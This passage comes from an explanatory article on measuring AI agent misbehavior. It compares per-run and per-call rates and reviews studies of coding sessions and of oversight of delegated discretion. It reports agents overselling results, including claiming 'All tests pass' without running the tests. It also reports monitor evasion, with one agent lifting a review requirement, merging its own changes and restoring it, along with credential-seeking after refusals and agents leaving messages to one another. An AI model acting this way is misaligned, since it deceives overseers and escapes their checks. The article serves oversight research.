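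Searching only the agents' final reports would be quicker but much less reliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a report covered about one in eleven of the agent's actions, and that a model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Some reports included results that the log didn't support, such as "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had never run the tests. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. The shop's agent did much the same when it reported clearing the old test orders. A search of final reports would therefore be worst at finding runs in which an agent did something nobody expected.

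### Comparing systems

A buyer who wants to know how often an agent breaks a rule has to ask whether the rate is per run or per call. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls in each of 1,000 runs, and 10 of those runs break a rule five times each. The agent breaks the rule in 1% of runs, but in only 50 of 200,000 calls, or 0.025%. Both figures are correct, and the company selling the agent will probably prefer to report the smaller one.

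The choice of unit can also change which system looks better. In this table, A is the agent just described, and B and C are invented competitors.

| | Runs with a breach, of 1,000 | Breaches in each | Calls per run | Rate by run | Rate by call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 200 | 1% | 0.025% |
| B | 50 | 1 | 200 | 5% | 0.025% |
| C | 10 | 5 | 50 | 1% | 0.1% |

A and B have the same breach rate per call, but a customer of B is five times as likely as a customer of A to have a run go wrong. C breaks the rule as often as A, but its rate per call is four times as high because its scaffold does the same work in fewer calls. The run is the better unit when one breach is enough to do the damage, as it was at the shop. A count of breaches is more useful when each one adds to the harm, as when an agent charges customers the wrong amount. Runs also vary in size, so comparing systems by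 their rate per run is fair only if they do similar tasks.

In August 2026, researchers published a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from their own work. A model judged each session for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check on its own work without permission, and overselling, in which it reports more success than the evidence supports. The researchers counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, and found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

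Each session with misbehavior counted once toward the 1.9%, however often the agent misbehaved in it. SWE-chat now has almost 18,000 sessions and 2 million tool calls, or roughly 110 calls per session. If each bad session contained one bad call, 1.9% of sessions would be about 0.017% of calls. But some misbehavior spans several calls. In one session, the agent removed the requirement that someone review changes to a project's main code, merged its own changes, and restored the requirement. Anyone counting calls would need a rule for whether this was one breach or three.

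Sessions aren't an ideal denominator either, because many had no review or test for the agent to evade. If, for illustration, only a quarter had one, the rate among those would be 7.6% rather than 1.9%. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion also came from a single user, whose sessions had unusually detailed rules about review. SWE-chat as a whole is unevenly distributed across code repositories. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reports that in a filtered set of its sessions, about 31 of every 100 chosen at random would come from one repository, so the study used at most four sessions from each. The 1.9% is therefore a poor guide to what a typical developer will see, even though it describes these sessions fairly.

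*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses a wider sample of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Because 5,785 of those sessions also come from SWE-chat, any agreement between the two studies would be weaker evidence than if their data were separate. A buyer couldn't rank models by comparing their rates in either source, because developers choose different models for different work. A fair ranking would require giving every model the same tasks.

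The set of runs that researchers include can matter even more than the unit. The first three intrusions that Anthropic found involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in its first search. All four intrusions involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts in its second search. People want to know how often a model that has been told to hack something attacks outsiders if it can reach the internet. The first figure comes closer to measuring that, because most of the 481 million transcripts in the second search provide little evidence about it.

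Sometimes the overseer has no choice of unit. Anthropic's outside customers build their own agents on its models, and the company has no reliable way to join their separate requests into sessions, so its autonomy study sampled 998,481 single tool calls. The researchers used a model to judge each call together with the conversation that led up to it, but they couldn't follow an agent's actions over a longer stretch. They also often couldn't tell whether an action was real, so some of the financial trades and data thefts may have been tests.

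The estimate that 0.8% of calls are irreversible doesn't show how those calls are distributed across runs. In runs of 200 calls, the average is 1.6 irreversible calls per run. Every run could contain at least one, or they could all fall in less than 1% of runs if those runs contained no other calls. A regulator deciding how closely to supervise agents would want to know which is closer to the truth, but can't tell from a sample of separate calls. Anthropic also warns that such a sample gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that makes 200 calls per run appears 40 times as often as one that makes five, if people use both equally often.

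### Examining what people leave to the agent

Passi and Singh argue that oversight has to account for discretion, by which they mean the judgment about how to do a job, and which older machines were rarely given. A driver who relies on an airbag delegates an action, while someone who gives an agent a goal also delegates discretion. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either stage even when every command runs without an error.

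Their clearest case comes from the same fly laboratory. An agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to stand for the whole group, when it should have averaged the speeds of each fly and then averaged across the flies. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The problem did not show up in a check of the output, and it would not have shown up in a check for failed or forbidden calls. The team found it by comparing the agent's steps with the laboratory's accepted method.

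On this view, a reviewer examines a choice that someone left to the agent. At the shop, the engineer's request didn't cover what to do if the database refused access, and the standing instruction not to ask questions ruled out the safest response. Anyone who approved the setup could have noticed this before the run. For the other tasks, a monitor could pay special attention after a refusal, an auditor could search old runs for refusals, and a buyer could compare how often each agent looks for another credential after one. The denominator for that rate is sensible because it excludes runs in which the agent didn't face this choice.

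Choices are also hard to use as a unit because logs don't record them, so someone has to infer them from the surrounding calls and instructions. People can't list every open choice beforehand either. The biologists argued about this when they wrote instructions for their agents. Short instructions left the method to the agent, while detailed ones risked giving it the solution and would be too much to expect from an ordinary user. The evidence comes mainly from fieldwork in one laboratory, and Passi and Singh haven't tested whether people who examine discretion catch more failures than people who read transcripts.

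They are more convincing when they say that a user can't be the only safeguard, because a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. They want the companies that build agents to make the work easier to inspect, and they want the organizations that deploy agents to give reviewers enough time and the authority to stop a run.

Singh's proposal for OpenAI addresses that authority by having a safety team review the findings of the research and security staff before any restart, with the power to refuse and a duty to record its reasons. The team would have to consider what agents could do with one another's discoveries, as well as what each had been assigned. When OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7 with a rebuilt package server, the team would have had to ask whether the agents could still leave each other messages, as well as whether the server was working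 again.
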